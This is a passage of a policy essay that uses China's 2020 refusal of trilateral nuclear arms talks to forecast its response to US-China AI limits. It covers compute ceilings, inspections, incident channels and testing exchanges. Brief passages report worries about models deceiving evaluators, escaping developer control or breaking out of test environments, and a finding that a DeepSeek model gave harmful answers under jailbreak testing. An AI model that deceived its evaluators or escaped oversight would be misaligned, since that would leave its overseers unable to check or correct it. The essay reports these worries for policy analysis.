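In September 2019, Wu (2019) put the three stockpiles at 3,800 warheads for the United States, 4,350 for Russia and about 290 for China. These figures leave out retired warheads, so the American advantage over China is about 13 to 1 rather than the 20 to 1 that Fu Cong quoted. SIPRI's slightly higher figure for China would make it about 12 to 1. The table applies four kinds of limit to Wu's figures. The 50 percent cut and the 1,000-warhead ceiling are illustrations that nobody proposed.

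| Limit on stockpiles | United States | Russia | China | US-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 3,800 | 4,350 | 290 | 13 to 1 |
| Equal cut of 50 percent | 1,900 | 2,175 | 145 | 13 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 290, may rise to 1,000 | 3.4 to 1, falling to 1 to 1 if China builds |
| Cut to China's level | 290 | 290 | 290 | 1 to 1 |

A freeze would not have required any country to give up warheads, but it would have constrained China the most, because China was enlarging its force and would have had to stop.

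The equal percentage cut would keep the ratio between the two arsenals the same but could leave China less safe, even though China would dismantle only 145 warheads and the United States 1,900. If a surprise attack destroyed nine in every ten of China's warheads, China would have 29 left to retaliate with before the cut, but only 14 or 15 after it. A similar attack on the United States would leave it with 380 before the cut and 190 after, which is still enough to destroy any country.

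Under an equal ceiling of 1,000 warheads, the United States would give up 2,800, nearly three-quarters of its stockpile, and Russia would give up 3,350, while China could add 710. A ceiling high enough to require no US or Russian cuts would let China add even more. Responsible Statecraft (2020), an online foreign policy magazine, noted that New START's cap of 1,550 deployed warheads was about five times China's whole arsenal.

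Fu said that if the United States and Russia offered to cut their arsenals to China's level, China would accept "the next day". The United States would scrap 3,510 warheads, or 92 percent of its arsenal, and Russia would scrap 4,060. China would scrap none and would only have to stop adding warheads.

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Toward Trilateral Arms Control*, considered a similar list for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, after a workshop with American nuclear experts. They thought China would almost certainly refuse a treaty that explicitly preserved the existing inequality. They cited China's build-up and its sensitivity about the "unequal treaties" that Western powers imposed on it before 1949. A freeze would also preserve the inequality in practice, they wrote, but might offend China less because the same wording would apply to everyone. The United States and Russia would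 dislike an equal treaty because it would either legitimise a Chinese build-up or force them to cut their arsenals to China's level.

Stronger powers also refuse limits based on their position. Kroenig and Massa say that Washington would like to keep a clear edge over China, and they doubt that any single framework would suit all three countries. On this account, the talks could have failed even if no country opposed arms control.

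They did describe a way for the United States and Russia to offer China something in return for a freeze that would leave it behind. The two countries would sign a treaty with two caps, and the lower cap would take effect only if China agreed to a verifiable freeze. If the lower cap were 1,000 stockpiled warheads, the American advantage over China would fall from 13:1 to about 3.4:1 without China building anything.

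A rule can also favour the leader even if it is identical for all three countries. Kroenig and Massa give the example of a ban on producing more plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The United States had already made all it needed and stopped, while China probably had enough plutonium for 400 warheads and at most 800. Kroenig and Massa expected China to be wary of a production ban. Yet a weaker state with a reason to refuse such terms doesn't always do so. China signed the 1996 nuclear test ban, which, as Wu notes, froze a gap of 1,050 American tests to 45 Chinese ones.

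### Counting launchers instead of warheads

The size of the gap depends heavily on what negotiators count. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Pompeo Opens the Door to Deep US Nuclear Cuts* compared only long-range warheads and found some 3,700 American to 140 Chinese, or about 26 to 1. Wu puts China's deployed total under New START's rules at almost zero, because China keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. A freeze on that count would have barred China from deploying almost any warheads.

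The three countries have similar numbers of launchers, meaning the missile launchers and bombers that deliver the warheads. Zhao compared the totals in his chapter of *Trilateral Arms Control?*, a 2020 report from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. The United States had 668 deployed launchers and heavy bombers, and Russia had 513. China had 662, counting its medium-range land-based missiles, which the other two did not have, and 24 launch tubes on submarines about to enter service. All three could therefore have accepted the same ceiling without immediately dismantling anything. Zhao thought Beijing could regard this as balanced, partly because it would not join as the junior partner of two former superpowers.

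Zhao believed China would find it even more appealing if the ceiling also counted missile defense interceptors. If four interceptors counted as one missile, the United States would have to remove ten missiles to deploy 40 more interceptors. The Carnegie Endowment proposed its own trilateral treaty on launchers and bombers in 2021.

The American arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis revived the idea of a trilateral limit in November 2026, two days after Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposed that each country pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, the same limit as New START. All three are already under it, so none would have to cut its forces. Countries can count missiles and bombers by satellite, so he thinks the pledge would need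 only a political commitment and an agreed list of weapons, not inspections. He admits that the rules fit China awkwardly, particularly its empty missile silos and its H-6N bomber. Because the pledge would cap launchers but not warheads, China could still move towards parity.

That last weakness is probably why Beijing could tolerate the pledge. ECFR reports Lewis's point that China is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loads every launcher it has, and concludes that the limit "could be palatable" to China. It also warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. Satellite photographs of a silo may not show whether it holds a missile.

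The 700-launcher pledge would be a good test of the structural explanation and would take little effort. It would leave China room to expand its arsenal, treat all three countries alike and keep inspectors out. If Beijing still refused, the gap in arsenal size would be a poor explanation.

### Why inspections cost the smaller side more

A small arsenal also depends more on secrecy than a large one does. To disarm a country in a first strike, an attacker has to find nearly all of its weapons. The United States has 400 land-based missiles in silos at known locations, but it also has hundreds of warheads on submarines, so it gives away very little by letting inspectors visit the silos. Wu writes that China's deterrent relies on concealment and mobility, and argues that inspections like those in the US-Russian treaties would undermine it and make Chinese compliance impossible.

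Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and its enemy knows where 70 of them are. The enemy can expect the other 30 to survive an attack and be fired back, which is a strong reason not to attack. If inspections reveal 25 of the other 30, only five would survive, and missile defenses might stop those. A country with 3,000 missiles could reveal the same proportion and still have 150 hidden.

This explains China's reluctance to disclose warhead locations better than its reluctance to disclose totals. If Beijing had announced that it had 290 warheads, it would have told American planners roughly what they already believed, and they still would not have known where to aim. Wu more or less concedes this in the same article, where he attributes China's lack of transparency to political and cultural traditions "rather than security concerns" and says that China could be much more open without endangering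 itself. In the IFSH chapter, Zhao also traces China's opposition to transparency to a culture of military secrecy. Lo's *American hostility means China can’t come clean on its nuclear arsenal* reports that Fu Cong instead blamed American hostility for China's ambiguity about its numbers. If Wu and Zhao are right, some of China's secrecy is habit, which fits McGuire's explanation better than this one.

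Zhao also reports that many Chinese security experts believe stronger countries can keep developing banned technology in secret, leaving China as the only one to obey an agreement. That fear should make China want tough inspections of its rivals. But rivals will demand the same access in return, and the smaller side has more to lose by granting it. Zhao's own proposals avoid this problem by starting with political commitments and leaving verification for later. He also suggested that the United States and Russia let Chinese observers watch their inspections, without asking to visit Chinese sites in return, so that China could see how verification works.

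### The same limits applied to training compute

The next table applies these limits to AI. It starts from the earlier example of 10 American units to 4 Chinese and assumes both would double every year without limits. All the numbers are invented. Each cell gives the American figure first.

| Limit on the largest training run | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
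| None | 10 and 4 | 20 and 8 | 40 and 16 | 80 and 32 |
| Freeze | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Equal cut of 50 percent, then held | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 10 and 4 | 20 and 8 | 20 and 16 | 20 and 20 |
| Cut to China's level, then held | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

The freeze and the percentage cut keep the American advantage at 2.5 to 1. The equal ceiling stops the United States after one year, while China keeps growing until it draws level. In this example China is about 16 months behind, the time its compute takes to grow from 4 units to 10, so it reaches the ceiling about 16 months after the United States. Whatever the numbers, if the follower keeps up its pace, the leader's advantage under an equal ceiling lasts only as long as the follower's lag.

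The length of the actual delay therefore matters. If McGuire's eight-month estimate applied to compute and China's compute kept growing at the same rate, an equal ceiling would erase the American lead in the largest training runs within eight months of halting American growth. But McGuire is estimating the delay in general AI capability, which also depends on the quality of methods and data, and a compute ceiling would not limit those.

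His other figure suggests a much larger gap. It puts Chinese output of AI computing power at about 2 percent of the American firms' total, a disadvantage of roughly 50 to 1. The two estimates are compatible because Chinese firms also use American chips and, he says, copy the abilities of American models. Both are one informed advocate's estimates. McGuire does not explain how he arrived at either number, and he is arguing for tighter export controls, which a small lead that could be extended would justify.

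If the 50-to-1 figure is even roughly right, an equal ceiling on the largest training run would still let American companies carry out many more runs at the permitted size, test more ideas and serve far more customers. Lewis's pledge is similar, since it equalizes launchers but not warheads. Beijing would therefore gain less from such a ceiling, and Washington would lose less, than the table suggests.

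### What an inspector would learn in a data centre

The concealment argument carries over to AI only in part. It depends on what the inspectors get to see.

Wu fears that nuclear inspections would help to destroy the capability they were supposed to count. The closest parallel in AI is an inspection that reveals where China's chips came from. If Chinese companies are training models on smuggled American chips, as McGuire says, an inspector who records which chips are in a data center would be collecting evidence of a crime under American law. Washington could use that evidence to trace the dealers and close the smuggling route. The United States would run no comparable risk, because it imposes the controls. But the parallel depends on McGuire's claim about smuggling, and it would no longer hold if China could buy or make enough chips legally.

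China would give up much less by revealing where its data centres are than by revealing where its missiles are. A mobile missile is useful because nobody can find it, but a data centre works just as well if everyone knows its address. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they are big, fixed buildings with heavy power supplies. China would still give up something by providing a detailed map, since it could help a saboteur or a hacker.

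With inspections of model weights, by contrast, the country with the better models would have more to lose. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector with access to a company's computers might therefore be able to take its most valuable product, which a nuclear inspector cannot do with a warhead. McGuire already accuses Beijing of an aggressive campaign to steal American AI technology, so the strongest objections to this kind of inspection might come from AI companies in California.

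A weaker power also has a reason to want inspectors. China's fear that stronger parties will cheat in secret applies easily to AI, since a company might train a large model without announcing it. Beijing would have to weigh its interest in catching a hidden American training run against its interest in hiding where its own chips came from. It might prefer an agreement that checked total electricity use, for example, to a full inspection that included the chips, if anyone could make such a check reliable.

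### If China expects to overtake

An equal ceiling helps a follower catch up with the leader but then prevents it from passing the leader. A country that expected to pass the leader could therefore refuse the ceiling out of the same self-interest that led it to refuse the freeze.

The structural argument therefore has to be based on a comparison between where a country would stand under a limit and where it expects to stand without one. In the invented example, if Beijing expects the United States to reach 80 units in three years and China only 16, the expected gap is 5 to 1, and even a freeze at 2.5 to 1 would be an improvement. If it expects 80 and 32, a freeze would not change the ratio, while an equal ceiling would close the gap. If it expects 80 and 100, any equal ceiling would take away the lead it expects. The present gap is the same in all three cases, so it cannot predict Beijing's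 response on its own.

Chinese attitudes to conventional weapons show that the third case is a real possibility. Zhao wrote in the IFSH chapter that Chinese experts, after decades of faster economic growth, were highly confident of outcompeting their rivals in conventional forces. They believed time was on their side, so China did not seem bothered by the lack of conventional arms control.

It is less clear that Beijing feels this way about AI. McGuire says that China believes it can overcome the gap, which may mean only drawing level. China would be bold to count on passing a country with about 50 times its domestic chip output. A government that hoped only to catch up might like an equal ceiling as insurance, since it would guarantee parity in one respect, which China could otherwise only try to reach.

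China might also decline to discuss even an equal ceiling until it had caught up. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* predicts this for nuclear weapons and puts parity at about 1,780 warheads ready for use, which China might reach around 2035. Waiting makes some sense because the weaker party has little to trade and any negotiation brings demands for information. But a ceiling agreed that late could not help China catch up, so the prediction best fits a country confident of catching up without one. The prediction also resembles PLA scholars' advice to build first and negotiate later.

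These additions make the view more realistic but also easier to abuse, because its supporters could explain any refusal of an equal ceiling by saying that Beijing must have expected to win. To avoid that, they need to state beforehand what Beijing expects, based on something observable such as chip production. If China refused an equal ceiling while producing only a few percent as much computing power as American firms, the refusal would count against the view.

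### Predictions for the four offers

China would accept the AI incident channel, because a warning line does not limit what either country can build. It might resist having to describe the system that had failed, since this could show a stronger rival exactly where China was weak. It would also accept the exchange of model-testing practice, because the side that is behind usually has more to learn from comparing methods.

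This view differs most clearly from McGuire's on an equal ceiling on training compute. It predicts that Beijing would accept one in principle, provided that the ceiling is above China's present level and Beijing does not expect to overtake the United States soon. Beijing would still argue about the number. In the invented example, it would prefer 10 units to 20 because 10 would stop the Americans immediately. It would also prefer checks that revealed as little as possible about its chips. The United States might be the bigger obstacle. Kroenig and Massa expected Washington to dislike equal nuclear limits because they would end its advantage, and McGuire wants the American lead in AI to grow.

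On this view, China would refuse the inspected freeze unless it expected to fall much further behind without it. It would also refuse the same freeze without inspectors, because the gap would be just as permanent. If Beijing rejected the inspected freeze and then accepted an uninspected one, its main objection would have been to the inspectors, and the unequal numbers would have mattered much less than this view implies.

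## The view that China rejected the terms and the manner of the offer

When Fu Cong turned down the trilateral talks in July 2020, he called the invitation a ploy and objected to American motives as well as the size of the American arsenal. If he meant it, China may have been refusing one administration's badly made offer, and a better one might have succeeded. That would be encouraging for anyone designing an AI agreement, because Washington can change how it makes an offer far more easily than it can change the balance of power or Chinese strategic thinking.

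### Was the invitation a ploy?

Fu said Washington wanted to shift responsibility for ending New START onto China. He said its real aim was to escape all restrictions and "have a free hand in seeking military superiority" (Zhou, *Demand for trilateral nuclear talks 'unrealistic'*, 2020).

American officials tied the extension of New START to China's participation. In May 2020 Billingslea said that Russia must "bring the Chinese to the negotiating table" before it thought about any extension, in an interview the Luxembourg Forum reproduced as *Envoy Says China Is Key to New Arms Deal with Russia*. A month later, a US official named China's participation as one of three factors that would influence the decision, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trump Administration Weighs Extending New START Nuclear Treaty* (2020). An agreement with Moscow therefore depended partly on China, which had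 already publicly refused several times to join the talks.

Beijing had seen something similar happen to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Washington formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty. But American officials also insisted that China, which was free to build such missiles, was a key reason for leaving, as the American analyst David Santoro recounts in Ulrich Kühn's IFSH volume on trilateral arms control. Trump suggested a new INF treaty that included China, China declined, and the United States left in August 2019. Fu called the withdrawal "another act of unilateralism" in China's Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019). Then, in the week of Billingslea's first public speech, Washington announced that it would also leave the Open Skies Treaty, which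 allows unarmed observation flights over members' territory, as a Hudson Institute newsletter noted. Fu therefore had some reason to suspect that the United States would abandon New START too.

The vagueness of the offer is also a reason to suspect that the administration didn't want China to agree, since a government that did would normally say what China had to do and what it would get. But the administration may not have decided what it wanted. In early 2020, Santoro could not tell whether it wanted to bring China into New START or negotiate a new agreement.

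Washington's October 2020 offer to Russia of a one-year New START extension without China fits Fu's charge less well, because an administration that only wanted to be rid of the treaty could have blamed China and let it lapse. However, Washington also rejected an unconditional one-year extension. The October offer therefore shows that China's absence was no longer the obstacle, but not how much Washington wanted to keep the treaty.

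Trump's own interest in arms control seems genuine. He told Putin in March 2018 that he wanted to bring the arms race under control, according to Santoro, who thinks arms control appealed to Trump as a chance to show off his deal-making. In November 2026, ECFR reports, he was still pushing for "denuclearisation" talks with Xi and Putin, although New START had expired nine months earlier and he could no longer have been using the talks to escape it. Some of his officials in 2020 may have had other aims, but their public statements don't show whether they did.

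A sincere demand can also wreck a negotiation. The American Conservative's *What Trump Can Get Out of the Trilateral Shenzhen Summit*, an opinion piece that strongly favours three-way diplomacy, warned that insisting on China's involvement in an accord could be a "poison pill". For a forecast about AI, whether Beijing believed Fu matters more than whether he was right, and after the INF withdrawal it easily could have believed him.

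### The American defence

Billingslea answered that China's growth had made a two-country treaty obsolete. He said a three-way deal had the best chance of avoiding "an incredibly destabilizing three-way nuclear arms race", according to an Associated Press report in BusinessMirror. The magazine Coffee or Die quoted him arguing that the world had changed in the decade since New START and that China was trying to hide a "crash nuclear program".

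Santoro makes a fuller case for adding China before the other nuclear-armed states. He expected no growth in the British, French and Israeli arsenals, a few dozen more weapons in North Korea, and hundreds more in India and Pakistan, whose rivalry would mostly affect South Asia. China was expanding its arsenal steadily and secretively, and had the money to expand it much faster. Events have supported this part of the American case. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, says that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019.

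This justified inviting China, but not delaying New START's extension until China answered, because limits on Russia were worth having whatever China did. The Hamburg volume, written by an American, a Russian and a Chinese author, supports both extending New START for five years and beginning three-way engagement at once. China's growth also doesn't explain why Washington offered it so little.

### What might have been more acceptable

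None of the three authors thought trilateral arms control impossible. They agreed that it could not work if its only purpose was to constrain China, and that American missile defense was a serious obstacle.

The Chinese author Zhao argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* (2020) that an agreement limiting only nuclear weapons was effectively impossible. He thought even modest American cuts in return for a Chinese freeze would not help much, because China felt vulnerable mainly to American non-nuclear systems.

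Zhao therefore proposed trades across different kinds of weapons. In one, the United States would invite China to a joint, unclassified study of whether American homeland defenses could reliably stop North Korean missiles but not Chinese ones. China would consider saying more about the size of its arsenal and its plans. In another, Washington would disclose more about the space programs that worried Beijing, including space-based interceptors, and China would consider a moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons. Zhao also suggested that both countries stop testing missiles that destroy satellites by hitting them, because the debris endangers every country's satellites.

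His least ambitious proposal in the Hamburg volume was a freeze on INF-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific. China had between 1,250 and 2,650 ground-launched missiles in this range, and the United States had none. A freeze would have preserved China's advantage and met one of Fu's complaints, that Washington planned to deploy such missiles near China, so agreeing to it would have revealed little about whether Beijing would accept limits that hurt. A more balanced proposal set a single ceiling for ground-launched and air-launched missiles of that range. The American total, almost all air-launched, would soon reach about 2,000, so both countries would have had something to limit.

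Zhao was equally concerned with how Washington made its offer. He wrote that Chinese leaders could not, for political reasons, be seen starting talks under American pressure, and that no progress was possible while relations remained so confrontational. He wanted a high-level approach to Xi after the American election. Billingslea, by contrast, put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and hoped that other countries would press Beijing to attend.

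The three-country format may have been less of a problem than Beijing's statements suggested. Zhao thought the format had attractions for Beijing, because Russia could support China on missile defense and the talks would look less like a repeat of the Cold War.

These were a scholar's ideas about what his government might accept, and Beijing did not adopt them as proposals. Zhao found much wider and deeper scepticism about arms control among Chinese policy experts than among American ones. He attributed part of this scepticism to inexperience, which a better offer would not quickly overcome.

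### No first use

China also had its own proposals, chiefly a mutual pledge of no first use. Zhao says Beijing has long sought such an agreement with the United States and the other nuclear powers, and considers it the most important measure for reducing nuclear risk. In 2024, China proposed a multilateral no-first-use treaty at a preparatory meeting for the next NPT review conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

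Washington objects to a no-first-use pledge because of its allies. The United States promises to defend Japan, for example, and the possibility of using nuclear weapons first is meant to deter an overwhelming conventional attack. President Barack Obama's administration decided against no first use largely because allies argued that China's conventional forces were growing too strong. They feared that a conventional American response might be too weak and come too late. Zhao points out that the more conventional superiority Beijing gains in the region, the harder it becomes for Washington to give the pledge Beijing wants. If Washington gave it anyway, some allies might consider building their own nuclear weapons.

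The Chinese proposal has much the same defect that Beijing found in the American one. China already has a policy of no first use, so a treaty would commit it only to what it already promises, while the United States would have to give up part of its strategy for defending its allies. Inspectors also could not verify compliance, because the same missile can be used in a first strike or in retaliation.

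### Missile defense

Fu told Kommersant that nuclear weapons and missile defense were "two sides of the same coin", and that China would insist on discussing missile defense in any bilateral dialogue. His concern makes most sense when missile defense is combined with a first strike, because a defense that could do little against China's whole force could still be quite useful against the missiles that survived. Zhao says the United States appears to assume that it must fire four interceptors at each incoming long-range missile. Against 290 missiles with one warhead each, that would take 1,160 interceptors. If an American attack had already destroyed nine-tenths of the missiles, 116 interceptors would be enough to engage the remaining 29.

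The United States says its homeland missile defenses are meant for countries such as North Korea and Iran. In 2002 it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defenses. For the United States, a limit on interceptors low enough to reassure China could become too low if North Korea built more missiles. Accepting that China will always be able to retaliate would also worry Japan, which fears that a China secure against nuclear attack would be bolder with its conventional forces.

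Zhao's joint study would have tested whether this conflict had a technical solution, without requiring the United States to give up any interceptors. The problem has since become harder. Zhang notes that the United States is now building Golden Dome, a missile defense system that will include interceptors in space.

### Or was it a polite way to refuse?

If China finds fault with every American design and responds with proposals that Washington cannot accept, its objections to the terms may just be a polite way to avoid saying that it rejects limits altogether.

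Ford's invitation of December 2019 supports this suspicion. He proposed separate talks with China on strategic security, nuclear posture and doctrine, and the role of nuclear weapons in each country's security. No first use falls under those topics, and Beijing could have used the meeting to put forward its own proposals. The invitation included no cap, and it came six months before the flag incident. But Ford also spoke of "ultimately trilateral talks", and China may have feared that attending the first meeting would commit it to those. It could still have accepted on the condition that attending carried no such commitment.

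Fu's own ranking of his reasons also fits this view poorly. When Kommersant's interviewer asked whether American treaty withdrawals had influenced China's position, he replied that China had refused because of the huge disparity in arsenals, and only then added that the withdrawals had badly damaged American credibility. Fu therefore treated his own "ploy" charge as secondary. When she asked whether a new administration would change China's mind, he declined to comment on the election but said that the two countries had plenty to discuss.

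Still, the counter-offers were probably sincere. Washington has seriously considered a no-first-use pledge, so it might have agreed to one, and Beijing would have welcomed that. But China would want the pledge whether or not it was ever willing to limit its own weapons, so the offer doesn't show whether it was willing. The vagueness of China's proposals is also inconclusive. Zhao thought it unrealistic to expect detailed options from a country with so little experience of arms control, and wanted Washington and Moscow to draft them.

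Chinese complaints about coercion continued after Trump left office. China-US Focus' *A China-US Cooperation Checklist* called his attempt to force China into the talks "neither fair nor practical", but saw ample room for bilateral cooperation. The pressure had stopped by then, which made such optimism easier to express.

To learn whether Beijing's objections were real or just a polite refusal, Washington would have to fix what Beijing complained about and see how it responded. It could, for instance, propose Zhao's missile defense study privately, without demanding that China join trilateral talks afterwards. If Beijing accepted and then disclosed something about its arsenal, the terms had mattered, but they probably had not if it ignored the invitation or raised a new objection. Beijing could also settle the question by writing down a limit on its own forces and the American concession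 it wanted in return, because a government that only wanted to avoid limits would be careful not to propose terms that Washington could accept.

### The missing item in an AI offer

American controls on exports of AI chips could play the role that missile defense played in 2020. Competition over chips was in the background at the Shenzhen summit, as Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, and Chinese diplomats had already complained about the controls at the 2024 AI talks. Washington considers the controls, like missile defense, necessary for its security and might well leave them out of an offer. But an equal ceiling on training compute would let China catch up only if it could obtain enough chips to reach the ceiling. Beijing could fairly say that such a limit was equal only on paper and ask for chips in return. It could also ask because it expected Washington to refuse,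 which would raise the same doubt about its motives.

### Predictions for the four offers

If the terms and manner of an offer determine China's answer, the same AI proposal should get different answers depending on how Washington presents it. The table gives China's likely answers to two versions of each offer. In the first, American officials announce the offer publicly and press China to sign. In the second, the two governments negotiate it privately, and Washington includes something Beijing has asked for.

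| Offer | Public pressure, nothing in return | Private talks, with a concession |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Delays, or agrees and makes little use of it | Accepts |
| Exchange of model-testing practice | Refuses if it looks like an American check on China | Accepts if both sides share equally |
| Equal ceiling on training compute | Refuses and makes a counter-offer | Negotiates, and may accept |
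| Inspected freeze on frontier training | Refuses | Bargains over the level, the duration and the inspections |

The incident channel would be the easiest test, because it limits nothing and China could object to little except how Washington proposes it. If China refused a privately negotiated channel, the terms would be hard to blame. For the inspected freeze, even a generous concession might not be enough, since China would still have to accept a lasting disadvantage. But on this view, Beijing should at least name the changes it wants. If it flatly refused both versions of the ceiling and the freeze, the manner of the American offer would have made no difference.

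## The view that the nuclear case says little about AI

The other explanations disagree about why China refused trilateral talks, but they all assume that the reason would also apply to AI. However, AI may differ from nuclear weapons in ways that change what China would gain or lose from an agreement. The refusal may also be weak evidence of China's attitude even to nuclear limits, if almost any country in its position would have refused. These doubts weaken the 2020 refusal as evidence that China would reject AI limits, but they do not make China likely to accept them.

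### Counting and speed

Governments can count warheads, at least roughly, and the count changes slowly. The Pentagon, in a report quoted by Just Security, put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. At that rate, about 65 warheads a year, a one-year freeze would leave China with roughly a tenth fewer warheads than without one. If training compute doubled every year, a hypothetical rate, a one-year AI freeze would leave China with half the compute it would otherwise have had. Beijing therefore has more reason to refuse a short AI freeze than a short nuclear one.

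AI also has no agreed unit for comparing the two countries. American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 percent, according to Foreign Affairs, a ratio of 7 to 1. McGuire puts the gap at 50 to 1 in chip production and eight months in capability. Each government could insist on whichever measure suited it, which makes an equal ceiling harder to negotiate.

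A fixed ceiling on compute would restrain AI capability less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of compute. That might make China more willing to sign, since it could keep improving its AI under the ceiling, but it would also make the agreement less useful. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, warns that focusing only on what the two countries can agree on today could lock them into rules that become obsolete.

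### Companies and customers

States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies build most frontier AI. This difference is one of the main objections to the nuclear analogy in a Foreign Affairs essay, which the news site Minval Politika summarised in Russian under the title *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem with the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI"). *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) adds that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations.

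Beijing would therefore have to consider whether Washington could keep its side of a bargain. A president can order the military to take warheads off missiles. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other American agency, cannot stop a company from releasing one. Its arrangements with the companies are voluntary, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Beijing would have little reason to rely on an American promise to respect a training ceiling without a law to enforce it, which makes Chinese acceptance of either limit less likely. An incident channel would require less of Washington, although a government can only report an accident it knows about.

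Because AI has civilian value, a country also gives up more by accepting limits on it. A country loses no exports or medical research when it scraps a warhead, but a training run that a freeze ruled out might have produced a model for hospitals and factories as well as armies. Chinese companies release almost all their models as open source, so anyone can download and modify them, and China hopes this will embed them in infrastructure at home and abroad. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) warn that Beijing would see American pressure on open models as a backdoor way to hold back its competitiveness. These are strong reasons for China to reject a freeze, but weaker reasons to reject a ceiling well above its present level.

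Civilian science offers one encouraging precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The government first hailed the work, then punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to descendants, and required central approval for research on human gene editing. In the Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) use the case to argue that China will bring its safety rules into line with foreign ones, at least on paper. They mention no American concession in return. The case makes an exchange of testing practice look more likely, but it is a poor guide to whether China would accept a compute ceiling, because the gene-editing rules did not slow China down in a competition it was trying to win.

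### Dangers that don't depend on who leads

A Chinese warhead mainly threatens other countries, so a limit on it mainly makes other countries safer. Some AI dangers could harm China itself, whether it was ahead or behind in AI. Terrorists might use a model to make a pathogen, for example, or a model might escape its developers' control. Precautions against these dangers would be worth taking for China even if the United States took none. This difference between the two technologies favours agreement more than any other.

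In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) says both countries now take these dangers seriously. He cites the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks, whose results Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, called similar to his company's. The lab tested 18 models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, Knight and Singer report. China's cybersecurity standards committee has since published a framework in which it warns of models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments. The framework is only guidance, an analyst explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, sees misuse by non-state groups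 as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

MacCarthy and Schonander think this makes bargaining unnecessary. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who calls it modest but vital in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would adopt tests and safeguards for its own reasons and tell the other what it had learned. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as an example. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither made its own restraint depend on the other's.

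Shared danger therefore makes the incident channel and the exchange of testing practice more likely than the nuclear record would suggest. It raises the chances of the ceiling or the freeze much less, because a government can fear a runaway model and still prefer better safeguards to less training. It can also suspect the other side's motives. American government research found that a DeepSeek model gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time when tested with standard methods of getting round safety controls, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. Beijing could see that finding as a reason to improve Chinese models or as an American pretext for restricting them. The article *MAD problem* reports a fear in China that American laboratories use safety concerns to control how the technology develops.

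Not everyone agrees that common dangers lead to common limits. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), published in a Peking University journal, that nuclear regulators know what the danger is, though not always where it is. With AI, they write, regulators and developers share a "common ignorance", because nobody can reliably predict what form the danger will take. They also think the rival powers lack an agreed minimum of risk that both must avoid. These points are reasons to compare tests, and they make any particular ceiling hard to justify.

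In May 2026, the London think tank Chatham House saw room for progress with China on AI, including a possible hotline, even though China had already refused to discuss its warhead numbers (*Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal*). In September, Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing has treated the two subjects differently, but its agreement to discuss AI incidents leaves open how it would answer a proposal for numerical limits on AI.

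### A Cold War precedent for something less than a treaty

Knight and Singer also argue from nuclear history, but they use a more hopeful example, in which American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technology to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They propose that the two countries similarly discuss how to organise teams that probe an AI model for weaknesses, or how to run laboratory trials safely. The countries would not share the prompts that make a model misbehave or any dangerous biological information the model might reveal. This proposal is close to the second test offer and well short of a pact limiting AI.

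The same history is less encouraging about China in particular. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) found that earlier contact helped American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union succeed, while a lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND also warns that AI safety technology often has other uses, so Washington might be the side that holds back. Cold War precedents can therefore support several different forecasts.

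### How much can one refusal prove?

Even if none of these differences mattered, the refusal might still be weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, provides a way to work out how weak.

Imagine two possible Chinas, one hostile to every limit on its weapons and the other open to fair limits. Suppose the hostile China would have refused the 2020 talks with probability 0.95 and the open China with probability 0.85. These numbers are invented. The rule is:

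odds of hostility after the refusal = odds before × (0.95 ÷ 0.85)

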